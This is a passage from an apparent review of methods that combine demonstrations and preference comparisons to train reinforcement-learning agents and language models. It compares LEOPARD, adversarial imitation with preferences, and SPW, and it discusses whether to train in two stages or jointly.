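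Failed demonstrations had mixed effects too. In Cliff Walking, the combination of successful and failed demonstrations scored highest, at 883. According to the paper's text, the mixture of all three kinds of feedback was best for this task, but its table gives that mixture a score of 514. In Half Cheetah, adding failed demonstrations to the other two kinds of feedback reduced the reward from 5,650 to 3,640.

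All the feedback was synthetic. The demonstrations came from the best few programs trained on the true reward. The researchers also used the true reward to rank the demonstrations, which gave LEOPARD information the baselines could not use. The simulated annotator's random mistakes mostly followed the pattern that LEOPARD's choice model assumes. Demonstrations and answers from a person would be less orderly.

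### Adding preferences to adversarial imitation

*Adversarial Imitation Learning with Preferences* (Taranovic, Kupcsik and colleagues, 2023) presents another joint method, with a separate loss for each kind of feedback. It builds on adversarial imitation, in which a network called the discriminator rewards the agent for resembling the expert. Ibarz and colleagues likened this approach to their automatic labels.

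Taranovic and colleagues found that simply combining the two kinds of training worked badly. The discriminator's output is a poor reward for comparing trajectories because it depends on the current agent. Once the agent matches the expert, the discriminator can no longer distinguish them and gives every action the same score, so its output cannot account for an annotator's preference for one trajectory over another.

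Their solution corrects for the agent's own behaviour. Let π be the probability that the agent takes an action and q the probability that the expert takes it. A perfect discriminator of the kind they use outputs φ = ln π − ln q. The reward for judging comparisons is:

$$r = \ln \pi - \varphi = \ln q$$

Suppose the expert takes an action 80 percent of the time and the agent 40 percent. Then φ is −0.69, ln π is −0.92 and r is −0.22. When the agent also reaches 80 percent, φ rises to 0, but r is still −0.22. The comparisons can therefore refer to a fixed reward while the discriminator keeps changing.

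The preference loss also stops widening the gap between two trajectories' totals once the preferred trajectory has the higher one. The usual Bradley–Terry loss keeps widening it, which made training unstable when the two trajectories were about equally good.

Taranovic and colleagues tested the joint method on six simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a door or pressing a button. One baseline, modelled on the 2018 Atari work, copied a demonstration and then used PEBBLE to learn from comparisons. The joint method generally learned faster than this baseline.

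The clearest evidence that demonstrations and comparisons complement each other comes from a task in which a robot arm opens a window. The demonstrations were imperfect because they were recorded from a partly trained policy. The arm succeeded 7 percent of the time with one demonstration and no comparisons, 8 percent with one comparison per 5,000 steps and no demonstration, and 75 percent with both. With 20 comparisons per 5,000 steps, it succeeded 98 percent of the time without a demonstration, so the benefit of combining them depended on comparisons being scarce.

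Taranovic and colleagues' method did badly when Brown, Ek and Mullins tested it against LEOPARD. Its best score in Half Cheetah was 25, compared with LEOPARD's 5,650. Yet in Taranovic and colleagues' own Half Cheetah test, it eventually did about as well as PEBBLE. Brown, Ek and Mullins tested the method's two losses without its exploratory pre-training and its selection of uncertain pairs, which they argue could equally be added to LEOPARD, so their result doesn't show how well the complete method works.

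### Using demonstrations to interpret comparisons

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, object that the imitation and preference losses may conflict when both train the reward model. Taranovic and colleagues had already found such a conflict and designed their correction to remove it. Gao and colleagues did not test the corrected method, so they do not show that the problem remains.

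Their alternative has only one loss and uses demonstrations to decide which moments of a clip matter. With ordinary comparisons, the reward model often ends up giving nearly the same reward to every step. The new method, Search-Based Preference Weighting (SPW), finds the most similar demonstration step for each step of a clip. If the distance between them is d_t, the step's weight is:

$$w_t = \frac{e^{-d_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{-d_{t'}/\tau}}$$

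The temperature τ controls how strongly the weights favour similar steps. With τ = 0.7, the best value tested, three steps at distances of 0.2, 0.9 and 1.6 get weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. SPW multiplies each step's predicted reward by that step's weight, adds the results and puts the total into the Bradley–Terry formula.

The weights also apply to the losing clip, so the step that most resembles the expert's behaviour receives most of the penalty, even if the mistake was in another step. Training must rely on other comparisons to correct this.

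Gao and colleagues tested SPW on eight robot-arm tasks with one demonstration and either 100 or 200 comparisons. The agents learned from a fixed dataset and could not try new actions during training. The table gives success rates averaged over the eight tasks.

| Method | 100 comparisons | 200 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons alone | 45.2% | 42.5% |
| Copy the expert, then learn from comparisons | 41.5% | 41.5% |
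| Train the reward model on the demonstration, then on comparisons | 30.0% | 31.0% |
| Rank the demonstration above stored behaviour, as extra comparisons | 47.2% | 44.9% |
| SPW | 62.1% | 68.7% |

Neither two-stage method did better than learning from comparisons alone. However, a fixed dataset removes the main advantage of imitating first, because a better starting policy cannot collect better clips. These results are relevant to a robot that must learn from stored recordings, but are only weak evidence about hard-exploration games.

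Another test supports the concern about conflicting losses, at least for one design. Gao and colleagues used the same weights in an additional loss that trained the reward model to divide a clip's total reward among its steps in a particular way. With 200 comparisons, this version succeeded at a sweeping task 37 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for SPW. The losses may have conflicted, but it is also possible that the additional loss imposed a bad division of the reward.

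Unlike the LEOPARD tests, this study also included real annotators. With 200 human comparisons, SPW succeeded at closing a box 56 percent of the time and at sweeping an object into a hole 70 percent of the time. Ranking the demonstration above stored behaviour succeeded 2 percent of the time at closing the box and 40 percent at sweeping.

### The same order in language models

Developers of language models usually train them on written examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) before using preferences or another reward. Brown, Ek and Mullins list this with the Atari method and DemPref as examples of the same pattern. They trace the preference stage to 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues, but they do not claim that language-model developers took the two-stage order from the Atari work. The similarity alone is not evidence of influence, because imitating first is an obvious way to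 get a usable starting policy.

According to the survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026), fine-tuning on examples is essential when a model does not know the task or rarely produces a good answer by itself. Montezuma's Revenge presents the same difficulty, so the reason for starting with demonstrations is similar. The survey reports that fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning usually works best when a reliable reward model is available, although the first stage may make the model generalise less well.

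*Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* (Fernando, Shen and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical argument against training in stages. It proves that, for a simplified language model and some datasets, two-stage training leaves a gap from the best compromise between the two objectives that doesn't close however long each stage lasts. The theorem covers training on preferences first and examples second, the reverse of the usual order. It also assumes that the user wants the model to keep doing well on both objectives. If the examples are only there to get training started, forgetting some of them may not matter.

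Their remedy is to alternate between the objectives. At each step, one version trains on either examples or preferences, picked at random, which takes much less memory than computing both losses together. With an eight-billion-parameter model, their joint methods scored up to 3 percent higher than two-stage training on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and increased the win rate on preference data by up to 31 percent. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) classifies the forgetting they found as low, at about 2 percent on MMLU.

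Studies of reasoning problems disagree even about the simplest joint method, which adds the imitation loss to the reinforcement learning loss with equal weight. In preliminary tests for *SRFT* (2025), this method learned more efficiently than two-stage training. A model trained with 350 steps of imitation and then 150 steps of reinforcement learning got temporarily worse when the second stage began, possibly because it was forgetting the examples. But in *Beyond Two-Stage Training* (2025), adding the losses gave the worst results of all, well below reinforcement learning alone. Two-stage training started well there, but its advantage faded. These opposite results suggest that the joint method's success depends on details such as the relative size of the two losses, which doesn't have to be chosen when the stages are separate.

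More careful mixtures, such as the gradual schedule of Zhang and colleagues, have done better. But in the most recent comparison, *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (April 2026), the traditional order of fine-tuning first and reinforcement learning second beat methods that mix an expert's answers with the model's own. For reasoning tasks, developers therefore have no strong reason yet to give up the simpler two-stage procedure.
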